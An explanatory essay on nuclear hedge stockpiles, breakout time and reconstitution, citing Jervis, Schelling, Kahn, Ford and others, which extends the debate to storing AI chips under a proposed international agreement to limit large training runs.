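# Whether hedge stockpiles make deeper arms cuts possible or invite breakout, from nuclear warheads to stored AI chips

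## What are hedge stockpiles and breakout?

When two rival states agree to a lower limit on some class of arms, each must either destroy or store its surplus. A state that stores its surplus has a *hedge stockpile*, or reserve, of usable arms or equipment that it keeps out of service in case the agreement fails, a rival changes course or a technical fault occurs. The United States has kept a reserve of nuclear warheads since the early 1990s, and most writing on the subject concerns nuclear weapons. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a similar choice, where the surplus would be computer chips.

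Stored arms can return to service. That is their value as insurance, and it is also why a rival may object to them.

### The terms

The word "hedge" comes from American nuclear planning. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, uses it for the practice of maintaining warheads in case of unforeseen events, such as the failure of a whole warhead type or class of missile, a change in the geopolitical situation, or an advance in an adversary's weapons or defences. If a fault disabled every warhead of one design, for example, the United States could replace them with stored warheads of another. Anna Péczeli wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hedging and Strategic Stability*, during the Obama administration, that the military wanted the reserve in case the world turned hostile again, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks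 after the warheads, wanted spares for an ageing arsenal.

*Breakout* is a fast move beyond an agreed limit, open or secret, meant to gain an advantage before others can respond. According to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, critics of a nuclear deal with Iran worried that Iran would sign, reverse course, throw out the inspectors and rush to build a bomb.

*Breakout time* is the time from the decision to break a limit to a militarily or strategically useful result. People who quote a figure for it often disagree about when to start and stop counting. In the negotiations with Iran, the usual count began when other states recognised that a dash for the bomb was under way. It ended when Iran had enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, for one weapon. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Effective Breakout* summarises an objection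 by Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association. He argued that Iran would still have to turn that material into a weapon, and would need more than one weapon for an arsenal. He therefore wanted negotiators to also consider "effective breakout", the time Iran would need to build a credible force of several weapons. Counting from recognition also leaves out any time the dash went unnoticed. Counting from the decision includes that time, so it can overstate how long other states have to respond.

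*Upload* means putting stored warheads back on missiles or bombers that have room for them. An American submarine-launched missile can carry eight warheads, and Péczeli put the usual load at four or five. That left three or four empty places on each missile, which the navy could fill from storage without building new missiles.

*Reconstitution*, a larger undertaking, means rebuilding a reduced or abolished arsenal from stored parts, factories or knowledge. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London verification group VERTIC, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) imagined a state that gives up all its nuclear weapons and decides a year later, perhaps after a change of leadership, to rebuild them. If the state had got rid of its fissile material and production plants while it was still reducing its arsenal, it could not rebuild promptly. If it had waited until the last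 warhead was gone to start that work, it probably would not have finished within the year and would still have most of what it needed to rebuild.

That example also shows what *irreversibility* means in arms control, which is how costly and slow a reduction is to undo. Cliff and colleagues argued that the all-or-nothing dictionary sense is useless for disarmament, since a determined state can always rearm, and proposed a scale of cost and difficulty instead. A plutonium core in a vault ranks near the bottom of the scale, because technicians could put it straight back into a warhead. Highly enriched uranium that a state has diluted into reactor fuel ranks higher, because the state would have to enrich it again.

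*Monitored storage*, in which seals, cameras or inspectors watch over the surplus, does less to make cuts irreversible than it may appear to. As Cliff and colleagues stressed, verification can detect a move to rearm and so warn other states, and the risk of detection may deter the move, but monitoring does not physically stop a state from taking the surplus out of storage.

### Four places to keep the insurance

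The most obvious form of insurance is a finished weapon in storage. A state can also keep weapon components, the capacity to produce weapons, or just the knowledge of how to make them. These forms differ mainly in how quickly they can provide a usable weapon.

Finished weapons can usually be deployed first, though this takes longer than the phrase "ready reserve" suggests. *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd 2014) cited official planning times of six to 24 months for the readier part of the American reserve and 24 to 60 months for the rest. Warheads in deeper storage take time to prepare because they lack tritium, a radioactive gas that decays and needs regular replacement, and they may need new batteries and other short-lived parts. Limited numbers of trained crews, vehicles and equipment for loading warheads add to the delay. Boyd doubted that loading reserve warheads could make much difference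 in a crisis lasting weeks or even several months.

Stored components take longer because someone must still assemble them. The most important is the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the United States holds roughly 20,000 pits from dismantled warheads at a plant in Texas. Stored pits are valuable because new ones have been hard to make. The United States lost its large pit factory in 1989. According to Boyd, it then took an 11-year effort to certify the first replacement pit for one warhead type, and the laboratory that made them turned out about ten a year. A state with stored pits does not need to make new ones, but it still needs an assembly plant, explosives and the other parts.

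A state can also insure itself by keeping fewer spare weapons and relying on its capacity to design and produce more, which American officials call a *responsive infrastructure*. The Department of Defense treats stored weapons and production capacity as alternatives that a country can also combine. Before 1991 the United States had working production lines, and since then it has relied on stored warheads. In 2004 Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, set a goal of designing, developing and producing a new warhead within three to four years. Even that looked optimistic to Boyd, given how slowly the agency was carrying out its existing work.

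Knowledge is the slowest form and the only one that no agreement can remove. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, takes it as generally understood that disarmament can never be wholly irreversible in technical terms, because nobody can erase what people know about the weapons. Christopher Ford, a former American official, went further in the New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that states can rebuild what they once built from nothing, and far more easily, since everyone now knows that it is possible.

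The order is a rule of thumb, and the ranges overlap. A warhead in the least ready part of the American reserve might take five years to return to service, longer than Brooks's target for an entirely new one. Péczeli described the United States as keeping warheads in store, while Russia kept its factories running and could produce hundreds of new weapons a year. Russia might therefore produce new warheads faster than the United States could reactivate old ones. Whatever the order in a given country, its government can use these times to judge how soon its hedge would be available, and a rival can use them to judge how soon that government could break out.

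### Deployed, reserve and retired warheads

Published counts of nuclear weapons group them by status. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Reserve warheads are in storage, but the military still has custody of them and intends them for use. Retired warheads are largely intact but have left the military stockpile and are due to be dismantled.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles. The rest, a little over 2,400, were retired. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed. That leaves about 5,700 in reserve, so more usable warheads were in storage than deployed.

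The 5,700 warheads are counted by where they are, not why they are there, so they can't all be read as a hedge. India and Pakistan routinely keep nearly all their warheads in central storage, and China keeps most of its warheads there. Russia says all its short-range nuclear weapons are in central storage too. The American reserve of about 1,900 warheads is the clearest case of storage as deliberate insurance. Within that reserve, the Department of Defense distinguishes an "active hedge", whose warheads have their tritium and other short-lived parts in place, from an "inactive hedge", whose warheads do not.

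A retired warhead also remains a potential weapon until technicians dismantle it. Cliff and colleagues observed in 2011 that no treaty had yet required the United States or Russia to dismantle any warheads.

### Why the choice arises for AI

The behaviour of today's leading AI models depends on hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. An automated process called a training run adjusts these numbers repeatedly against large amounts of data until the model performs well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that negotiators could write a limit in either FLOP or FLOP/s.

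AI chips are processors specialised for this kind of work. Because they vary in power, analysts convert them into a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the computing capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. According to the commentary on a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and, running at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hundred times as many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 7.3 days if the work divided evenly among them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy those 1,600 chips for roughly a month.

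Anyone who wants to limit AI development can therefore start with the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them. A limit on chips alone would not halt progress, because better algorithms also improve AI, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. An agreement could cap or pause large training runs by gathering the chips in monitored facilities and checking how they are used, as the paper's draft would.

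Once large training runs stop, many of those chips are no longer needed for their original purpose. Their owners could destroy them, store them switched off under inspection, or put them to permitted use, such as running existing models. Permitted use has an imperfect parallel in nuclear arms control, where states convert bombers to conventional missions. Chips in permitted use are also a kind of reserve, even though they are not in storage, because they could quickly be moved to a training run if the monitoring failed or the owner's government expelled the inspectors.

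Breakout here means a rush to train a forbidden model, and the time it takes depends on what the state has kept. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that existing chips make breakout time too short for others to intervene. They judge that if the world decommissioned both its chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. A state that has chips but nowhere to run them falls between those cases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months.

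### The two rival arguments

One argument for keeping a reserve is that it makes deeper cuts possible. A government has reason to refuse a reduction it could never reverse, but with a reserve as insurance it can accept a lower limit. In 1984 the American writer Jonathan Schell extended this argument to a world with no warheads. In a passage that Boyd quotes, he wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", because any state that rearmed would expect the others to follow. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Cliff and colleagues cite, added that states would have less reason to hide a few weapons if they were allowed to keep the capacity to rebuild.

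The opposing argument is that a reserve invites breakout and sustains suspicion. A state with weapons or factories in reserve needs less time to cheat, and its lawful activity helps hide unlawful activity, a danger the same National Academy report described. In a crisis, each side may rush to rearm for fear that the other will do so first. Rivals who expect this will keep their own reserves and resist deeper cuts.

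## Why might a reserve make a state accept deeper cuts?

A government that gives up weapons under an agreement may later find that its rival secretly kept some or has begun to build more. If the government has a reserve, it can rearm in response, so the cheating does it less harm. The rival can foresee this response and so has less to gain by cheating. Both effects make a lower limit easier to accept.

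Americans have made versions of this argument since 1946, and *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces their history. Some of the writers it covers held that a reserve helps states reduce their arsenals. Others made the much larger claim that the ability to rebuild could keep the peace after states had destroyed their last weapons.

### The fear of being caught disarmed

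In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states arm against each other even when all would prefer not to, and began with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he took from Rousseau, a group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Trapping the stag represents disarming, and chasing the rabbit represents staying armed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to stay armed is greater because each state would do best if it stayed armed while the other disarmed. The table ranks the outcomes for one state, from best (1) to worst (4).

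| Outcome for the state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 1 | 2 |
| It stays armed, the other disarms | 2 | 1 |
| Both stay armed | 3 | 3 |
| It disarms, the other stays armed | 4 | 4 |

In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to disarm alone. Jervis thought the fear of doing so was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Good relations do not remove this fear, because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a government trusted when a treaty is signed may be replaced by a very different one.

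Some states have more reason for this fear than others. Jervis noted that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to make its intentions clear because geography protected it, while Austria, with strong powers all around it, could not. People looking at the same facts can also disagree about the danger. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe. A reserve that satisfies one government may therefore look far too small to another.

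### Losing less if the rival cheats

A reserve makes the outcome in the bottom row of the table less bad. Jervis, writing about security in general rather than reserves, explained why this makes cooperation easier. If a rival's cheating could ruin a state, the state has to decide in advance whether to trust the rival, and the safe decision is not to. A state that could survive the cheating can disarm, watch what the rival does and respond afterwards.

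Jervis gave the example of a proposal in Rhodesia, then under white minority rule, to guarantee white residents a fair price for their property if they left. Without the guarantee, anyone who expected an exodus would want to leave early, because late leavers would get less for their property and have more trouble finding a country to take them. With it, people would lose less by waiting, so more of them could risk staying. Similarly, a state that knows it can rearm later has less reason to refuse to disarm now. The guarantee had only been proposed when Jervis wrote, so the example is not evidence that it would work in practice.

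Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, applied similar reasoning to arms control. He wanted the United States to keep a "mobilization base", the industry and preparations from which it could quickly expand its forces. In 1960 he suggested that one of its main uses might be under an arms control agreement. In a 1984 book that Ford quotes, he wrote that a country with a base would be "much more secure in accepting agreements with some potential problems (like breakout)".

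This insurance works only if the reserve survives an attack and is ready in time. Experts at American weapons laboratories told Ford that an aggressor might plan an attack short enough to end before its victim could rebuild. The American reserve takes so long to prepare that it would come too late. The United States could threaten a response with its deployed warheads while technicians prepared the stored ones, but a state that had given up all its deployed warheads would have no nuclear response in the meantime.

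Production capacity is also hard to preserve because people forget how to do work they have stopped doing. In a shorter essay, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), Ford pointed to the trouble the United States had in the early 2000s remaking exotic materials for the W-76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Keeping the capacity is expensive too. President George H. W. Bush's unilateral cuts of 1991 roughly halved the rate of US nuclear weapons production, but American experts who studied the effect in 1992 found that the size and cost of the weapons complex had hardly changed, since most of the costs were fixed. A government that relies on factories as insurance has to keep paying for them through years when it needs almost nothing from them, and a later government may decide to stop.

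### Gaining less by cheating

The oldest version of the argument concerned factories and nuclear material. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants and stockpiles. But the plants would have to be in some country, and the Authority could not defend them against that country's army. The report conceded that any United Nations guard could be "little more than a token".

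Its solution was to spread the plants among nations, choosing the countries mainly for strategic balance and secondarily for economic need. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could take over the plants on theirs, so the seizure would bring little advantage. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small and, as far as practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. After a seizure, a country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, and everyone would know what it was doing. Each major power would have had a slow and visible way to rearm rather than a store of finished warheads.

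The balance would have taken years to establish, and until then the existing plants would have stayed in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* told Americans that if the plan broke down during those years, their country would be in a favourable position. But it also recognised that, as long as all the plants were American, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. The arrangement that made the plan safer for the United States would therefore have given the Soviet Union a reason to keep working on a bomb. The United States proposed a version of the scheme to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which failed, so nobody found out whether a balance of plants would have deterred a seizure.

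Jonathan Schell wanted the same kind of deterrence without an international owner. The treaty he proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) would have banned nuclear weapons but allowed regulated preparations for making them. Each country would have kept to an agreed state of readiness, so that threatened nations could answer a secret build-up with one of their own. He also called for a freeze on existing arsenals and for strategic defences, as The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* pointed out. Ford noted that missile defences could give the victims of a breakout more time to rearm, but that the violator's own defences could weaken their response.

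Schell's critics doubted that anyone could rearm quickly enough. In October 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from John Clarke, who understood Schell to be hoping for rearmament in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything it had, and that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons anyway. The later American effort to replace plutonium cores was slow, which supports his doubt about speed. His objection applies less to a country that has kept finished cores and other parts, as Schell's "preparations" might have allowed.

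The ability to rearm quickly deters cheating only if the victims would notice the cheating and be willing to rearm. The cheat must also expect to do badly in whatever follows. Kahn thought a strong mobilization base would convince Soviet leaders that breaking a treaty would start an arms race. That prospect would deter a government that expected to lose the race or end it no better off, but it might not deter one that expected to win.

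In the best case Jervis described, a state would lose little if others cheated but a lot if cooperation broke down. A reserve reduces the harm from cheating, but it can also remove the fear of a breakdown. If a state's reserve is so large that it no longer cares whether the agreement survives, other states have little leverage over it, and Jervis expected states that are more vulnerable to respond by arming. The reassurance argument is therefore strongest for reserves that can restore a balance but are too small or too slow to overturn one.

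There is some evidence that weapons a country could build, but has not built, affect how others behave. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance. Japan's foreign minister then said that, with this assurance, his country did not need nuclear weapons. Ford thought Japan had gained security because Washington feared it might build them. But Japan was influencing an ally that wanted to protect it, which is easier than deterring an enemy that wants to cheat. Ford also observed that the prospect of a country such as Iraq or Iran building a weapon can provoke an adversary as well as deter it.

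### Virtual arsenals

When the Cold War ended, several American writers tried to turn the idea into a way of planning forces. In 1990 two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, made a proposal for arms of all kinds, which was to keep small forces in service and develop other weapons only to a chosen stage before putting them on hold. They expected the weapons on hold to discourage rivals from cheating or resuming a build-up, because rivals would see they had nothing to gain.

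A 1993 study by RAND, an American research organisation, applied the proposal to nuclear weapons. The major powers would keep a few weapons to deter attacks on their homelands, along with the capacity to build many more, under intrusive international inspection. In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a book on his proposal for what he called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would take all their nuclear weapons out of operation, for example by removing the warheads from the missiles, and keep the parts for reassembly.

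| Proposal | What states would keep | Nuclear weapons in service | Time to answer a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) | Internationally run plants and small stocks on their territory | None | A year or more |
| Schell (1984) | Regulated preparations for making weapons | None | About a month, as Clarke understood it |
| Gold and Wagner (1990) | Weapons developed to a chosen stage | A small force | Depends on the stage chosen |
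| RAND (1993) | Capacity to build hundreds of weapons, perhaps up to 2,000 | A small number | Months |
| Mazarr (1997) | Warheads, missiles and other parts, stored separately | None | Days or weeks for a few dozen weapons |

The times in the last column run from days to more than a year, so these proposals would provide very different kinds of insurance. Mazarr's comes closest to a hedge stockpile, since the warheads would still exist. It would let a victim respond quickly but would also give a cheat the same speed, whereas the 1946 plan would have slowed both.

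In 2010, two American scientists, Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, suggested that a country unable to build nuclear weapons could ally itself with a former nuclear power that still could, much as American allies now rely on American warheads. They thought this arrangement plausible and effective. Kenneth Waltz, who believed that only existing weapons deter, thought such a promise would convince nobody abroad. Drell and Jeanloz also wrote that it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons could be stable.

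### Going lower and reaching zero

Kahn's reasoning helps explain why a reserve might help with reductions but fail at zero. He argued that a country can correct a violation only if the violation is small as a percentage of existing forces. Suppose two states have 1,000 deployed warheads each and one hides another 50, increasing its force by 5 per cent. If they had only 100 each, the same 50 would increase its force by half. A reserve of 400 would help the victim because it could eventually deploy 500 warheads, ten times the number hidden. It would also have 100 warheads in service while it brought the others back, whereas a state at zero would have none.

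If neither side had deployed warheads, a state that had hidden 50 would have a nuclear monopoly until its rival rebuilt its first weapons. Kahn therefore thought that complete disarmament would depend on almost perfect compliance, which he did not expect. Thomas Schelling feared that a war after disarmament would set off a race to rearm. Some of this danger also exists when states keep very few warheads, so the case that reserves help states make deeper cuts weakens as the limit approaches zero.

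Supporters of virtual arsenals also disagree about the politics. Mazarr held that states could adopt them without changing how they had viewed one another since the end of the Cold War. Much of the idea's appeal is that it would let rivals give up their weapons while they still distrusted each other. Drell and Jeanloz, however, expected zero to become possible only after international relations had greatly improved. Ford argued that if relations had improved that much, states might no longer need the ability to rebuild as a deterrent, and if they had not, states would probably refuse to go to zero.

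Harald Müller, a German scholar who supports abolition, objected to virtual arsenals as a permanent arrangement. He argued that they would preserve institutions with an interest in keeping the capability, and that those institutions would resist giving it up. He was willing to consider virtual arsenals as a temporary stage on the way to a world without them.

Ford concluded that the ability to rebuild warheads is useful for reductions whether or not it could ever keep the peace in a world without nuclear weapons. He relied mainly on American policy. After the Cold War the United States reduced its deployed warheads and kept a large number in reserve. The George W. Bush administration then proposed to rely less on stored warheads and more on the capacity to make new ones, and the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review took the same position. Moving a warhead from a missile to a storeroom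 lowers the deployed count but not the total, whereas replacing stored warheads with production capacity lowers the total.

Ford was judging an argument he had helped to make, since he had presented the policy to a disarmament conference in Nagasaki in 2007 as the Bush administration's special representative for nuclear nonproliferation. Official statements also cannot show that Washington would have refused the same cuts without a reserve. Ford found no clear evidence that the capacity to produce warheads had led Britain, Russia or France to keep fewer of them, although Britain was rebuilding that capacity, Russia remade its warheads every 10 to 15 years, and France had tested a simplified design that would be easier to manufacture.

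## Why might a reserve lead to mistrust and a race?

A reserve that protects a state if its rival cheats would also help that state to cheat. The rival cannot tell from the stockpile which purpose it serves, and in a crisis may not have time to find out. Critics therefore expect reserves to make an agreement more likely to collapse and the collapse more dangerous.

Most of these critics had in mind a world where states had abolished nuclear weapons and kept only the means to rebuild them. Some of their arguments are weaker for states that keep warheads in service as well as a reserve.

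### Racing to rearm in a crisis

*Crisis stability* is the condition in which no side gains by acting first when war or the collapse of an agreement seems near. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to shape deterrence theory, wanted arms control to strengthen it. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, favoured measures that would put retaliatory forces under less pressure to strike before an enemy destroyed them. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, predicted that after total disarmament "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons, to have chosen targets among one another's nuclear facilities, and to hold practice drills.

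In Schelling's account, a race can start even if no government wants nuclear weapons for their own sake. When a major war looks likely, a responsible government has to assume that others will start building, so it starts too, and the others reason the same way. Schelling saw several options for the first country to finish, any of which its government could call self-defence. It could use its few weapons against the enemy's bomb-making facilities while building more, threaten to use them unless the enemy stopped work and let inspectors in, or attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender.

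Suppose one country needs 30 days to assemble its first nuclear weapons from stored parts and its rival needs 40. If both start on the same day, the faster country has a nuclear monopoly for ten days. If the slower country starts 15 days before the faster one, it has a monopoly for five days. Each country therefore has a reason to start as soon as it suspects that the other might, and the slower one has a reason to act on weaker evidence.

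Schelling had seen a similar danger in the mobilizations of 1914. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he described how railways and army reserves combined into a process that was hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would have taken to launch one. Ford recounts that Germany's war plan required its army to reach major objectives before Russia's larger army had finished its slow mobilization. Germany would have lost its advantage by waiting, so the first order to mobilize, whichever power gave it, was in effect a decision for general war.

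Michael Mazarr, who proposed virtual nuclear arsenals, did not expect a rearmament race to end the same way. He thought it highly unlikely that states would adopt plans to launch their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. The German plan of 1914 committed the army to attack on a timetable, and a government rebuilding warheads would not need such a timetable. Ford replied that a written doctrine would be weak protection. The faster country could win the race by destroying the slower one's ability to rebuild, unless that ability were invulnerable, and a government that was losing a war might do so.

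Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and control, gave a different answer. He expected some forces to return to readiness gradually, early in a crisis. Together with inactive weapons that the enemy could not destroy, these forces would act as "ballast" and make the later stages less dangerous. He also noted that Soviet leaders had raised the alert level of their nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. Ford found the ballast argument an astonishing concession, and asked why countries should give up a few ready weapons in the first place if those weapons steady a crisis.

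That is a strong argument against abolishing nuclear weapons. But it doesn't rule out cutting forces to a level well above zero, because a state that stops there already has the ballast. Blair's observation about Soviet alerts is less reassuring than he made it sound. An unnoticed move causes no alarm, but a government that knows it could miss one has more reason to rearm on suspicion.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Alex Bollfrass, then working on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center in Washington, replied that Schelling had overrated what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. He argued that they are good at destroying cities, but that this does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the South gave up only when the Union had surrounded its armies. Bollfrass thought that countries that had agreed to disarm would have accepted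 this reasoning and arranged to answer violations with conventional forces. He expected them to weigh the consequences before rearming.

The point about cities does not quite apply to Schelling's scenario, in which a state uses its first weapons against the enemy's nuclear facilities. Bollfrass also assumed that the good relations that made disarmament possible would survive into the crisis, but states keep a reserve because they fear that such relations may not last.

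There is better evidence for the view that leaders would hesitate. Ford cites two writers who expected governments to rearm too slowly. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote the 1993 RAND study, wondered what American president would restart warhead production, except against an extraordinary threat, if doing so would set off rearmament around the world. David Kay expected governments to avoid finding violations because a finding would force hard choices. His examples included the Allied inspectors who, between the world wars, ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. If Wilson and Kay are right, a race is less likely than Schelling feared, but a reserve also does less to deter cheating.

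### Competing to be ready sooner

The slower country in the example could also solve its problem in peacetime by cutting its preparation time from 40 days to 30. Its rival would then have a reason to get down to 20, and the two could have an arms race without adding any warheads. Kenneth Waltz expected this kind of competition and wrote that countries with virtual arsenals would worry incessantly about falling behind in their ability to produce and deploy weapons.

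Waltz also rejected Jonathan Schell's idea that one country's factories could deter another's. "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods," he wrote, since only the products can deter anyone. He worried about what an aggressor could do while its victims were still building. He recalled a Cold War scenario, the "Hamburg grab", in which an enemy seizes a city before the other side can mobilize. By the time the victim has nuclear weapons again, it must decide whether to start a nuclear war over one city, and the enemy bets that it will not. During the Cold War, both sides had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which removed the temptation to move first. Waltz thought virtual arsenals would bring that temptation back.

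Schell could answer that the victims' factories only had to match the violator's output. This works if the victims can build roughly as fast as the violator and if the violator wants nothing it could seize before they catch up. It also assumes the violator wants nuclear weapons to gain an advantage over other nuclear powers. Ford pointed out that a country terrified of a neighbour's conventional army might welcome a return to nuclear arsenals on both sides, so the threat of others rearming would not deter it.

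Mazarr knew that unequal speeds were a problem, and he wanted states to manage them so that nobody could gain great leverage by moving fastest. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton suggested that the nuclear powers have their weapons establishments study which rebuilding capabilities each state could tolerate in the others, and settle the details by negotiation. An agreed limit on readiness would be the best remedy for a contest in speed, but it would be hard to write. Inspectors can count stored warheads more easily than they can measure how fast a country could deploy them, which depends on crew training, stocks of short-lived parts and plans that exist only on paper.

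Ford argued that a violator's missile defences could add to the contest, because its victims might prepare to rebuild a force big enough to overwhelm those defences. Such preparations would be elaborate and expensive, and other countries would have to judge whether anyone needed that much for insurance.

The race might also draw in more than two countries. Ford cites an estimate that by 1997 perhaps 40 countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, most of them as a by-product of civilian industry. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, feared what he called "wildfire" proliferation, in which countries that saw others preparing to rearm would step up their own preparations. Perkovich and Acton thought that once one of the existing nuclear powers insisted on keeping the ability to rearm, the others would either do the same or refuse to give up their last weapons.

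Still, countries do not always turn an ability into a race. Some scholars, including Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, have pointed to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which many countries have the technology to make. Ford doubted that any nuclear power would disarm on similar terms, because the convention has no system of verification and some of its members kept secret programmes. He did accept that the ability to build nuclear weapons was spreading whatever the nuclear powers did. He thought a deliberate plan to rebuild might be the least bad choice for a country that had given up its arsenal.

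### Telling a cautious owner from a cheat

A government that keeps warheads purely as insurance guards them, maintains them and trains people to load them, and so does a government that plans to break out. Both will say that their reserve is only for emergencies.

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states overcome this kind of mistrust, most fully in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other side does, whereas an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit the other side's cooperation. Both kinds of state will readily promise to cooperate, so the other side learns little from a promise. To be believed, a trustworthy state has to do something that an untrustworthy one would lose too much by imitating. Kydd interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, including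 his cuts to Soviet conventional forces, as signals of this kind.

Destroying a reserve can signal that a state isn't planning a breakout. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 units to any state, because its rival will then accept deeper cuts. A cautious state values its reserve of warheads at 6, since it hopes never to use it, while a state planning a breakout values its reserve at 15. The cautious state gains 4 by giving up its reserve to earn trust. The state planning a breakout would lose 5, so it keeps its warheads. A rival that sees a state destroy its reserve can therefore conclude that the state was cautious.

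The reverse inference, that a state keeping its reserve means to cheat, is weaker, because a cautious state that was more frightened and valued its reserve at 12 would keep the warheads too. How much suspicion a reserve deserves depends on what cautious states usually do. A rival might start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that a state means to cheat, and assume that every cheat keeps its reserve. If nine in ten cautious states would also keep theirs, seeing a reserve should raise the rival's estimate only to about 32 per cent. If just one in ten would, the estimate should rise to about 81 per cent. When most states in its position would keep a reserve, a government can fairly reply that its own proves nothing, but its rival still has to prepare for the 32 per cent chance that it means to cheat.

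Destruction is also less convincing if a state can keep a secret stock. Schelling thought that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in his freezer, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower would make the concealment doubtful. A cheat with such a stock could gain trust by destroying its declared reserve while giving up little. Bollfrass thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon, but those are the two countries with the largest reserves. A cautious state, however, may expose itself to a rival that does not follow if it destroys everything at once. It can reduce that risk by destroying its reserve in stages, provided each stage is still large enough that a cheat would be unwilling to copy it.

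A state's intentions become harder to read once it begins to rearm. Perkovich and Acton described a state that has no finished weapons but starts to rebuild them in a crisis to show that it will not back down. Its adversary, or a more powerful country protecting the adversary, sees a state building nuclear weapons and races to match it. They also imagined the excuses a state might offer if inspectors caught it at an early stage, such as that it had never intended to finish the weapons and had only wanted to warn off an adversary or make other countries intervene. This could be true, but the adversary would have no way to check before deciding what to do.

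According to Perkovich and Acton, this danger led the defence expert Michael Quinlan to prefer a world in which a few states had modest arsenals to one in which they had only the means to rebuild them. Schell had seen the slow return to nuclear weapons as an advantage, since it would give a threatened government a response short of using them. Perkovich and Acton agreed that it would be a real option, but thought the problem was that governments might take it.

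Schelling suggested one possible way out, without much confidence: a hurried "rearmament agreement" under which all the rivals would build small deterrent forces, watched by the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament. They would have to negotiate it in the middle of the crisis. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, later asked under what conditions states relying on the ability to rebuild would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might.

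### Storage sites as targets

From the late 1950s the United States worked to make its nuclear forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack. One method was to place its Minuteman missiles far enough apart that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Schelling worried that moving warheads into storage would undo this work. An attacker would need to hit 400 places to destroy 400 warheads on separated missiles, but might need to hit only four if the same warheads were in four storehouses.

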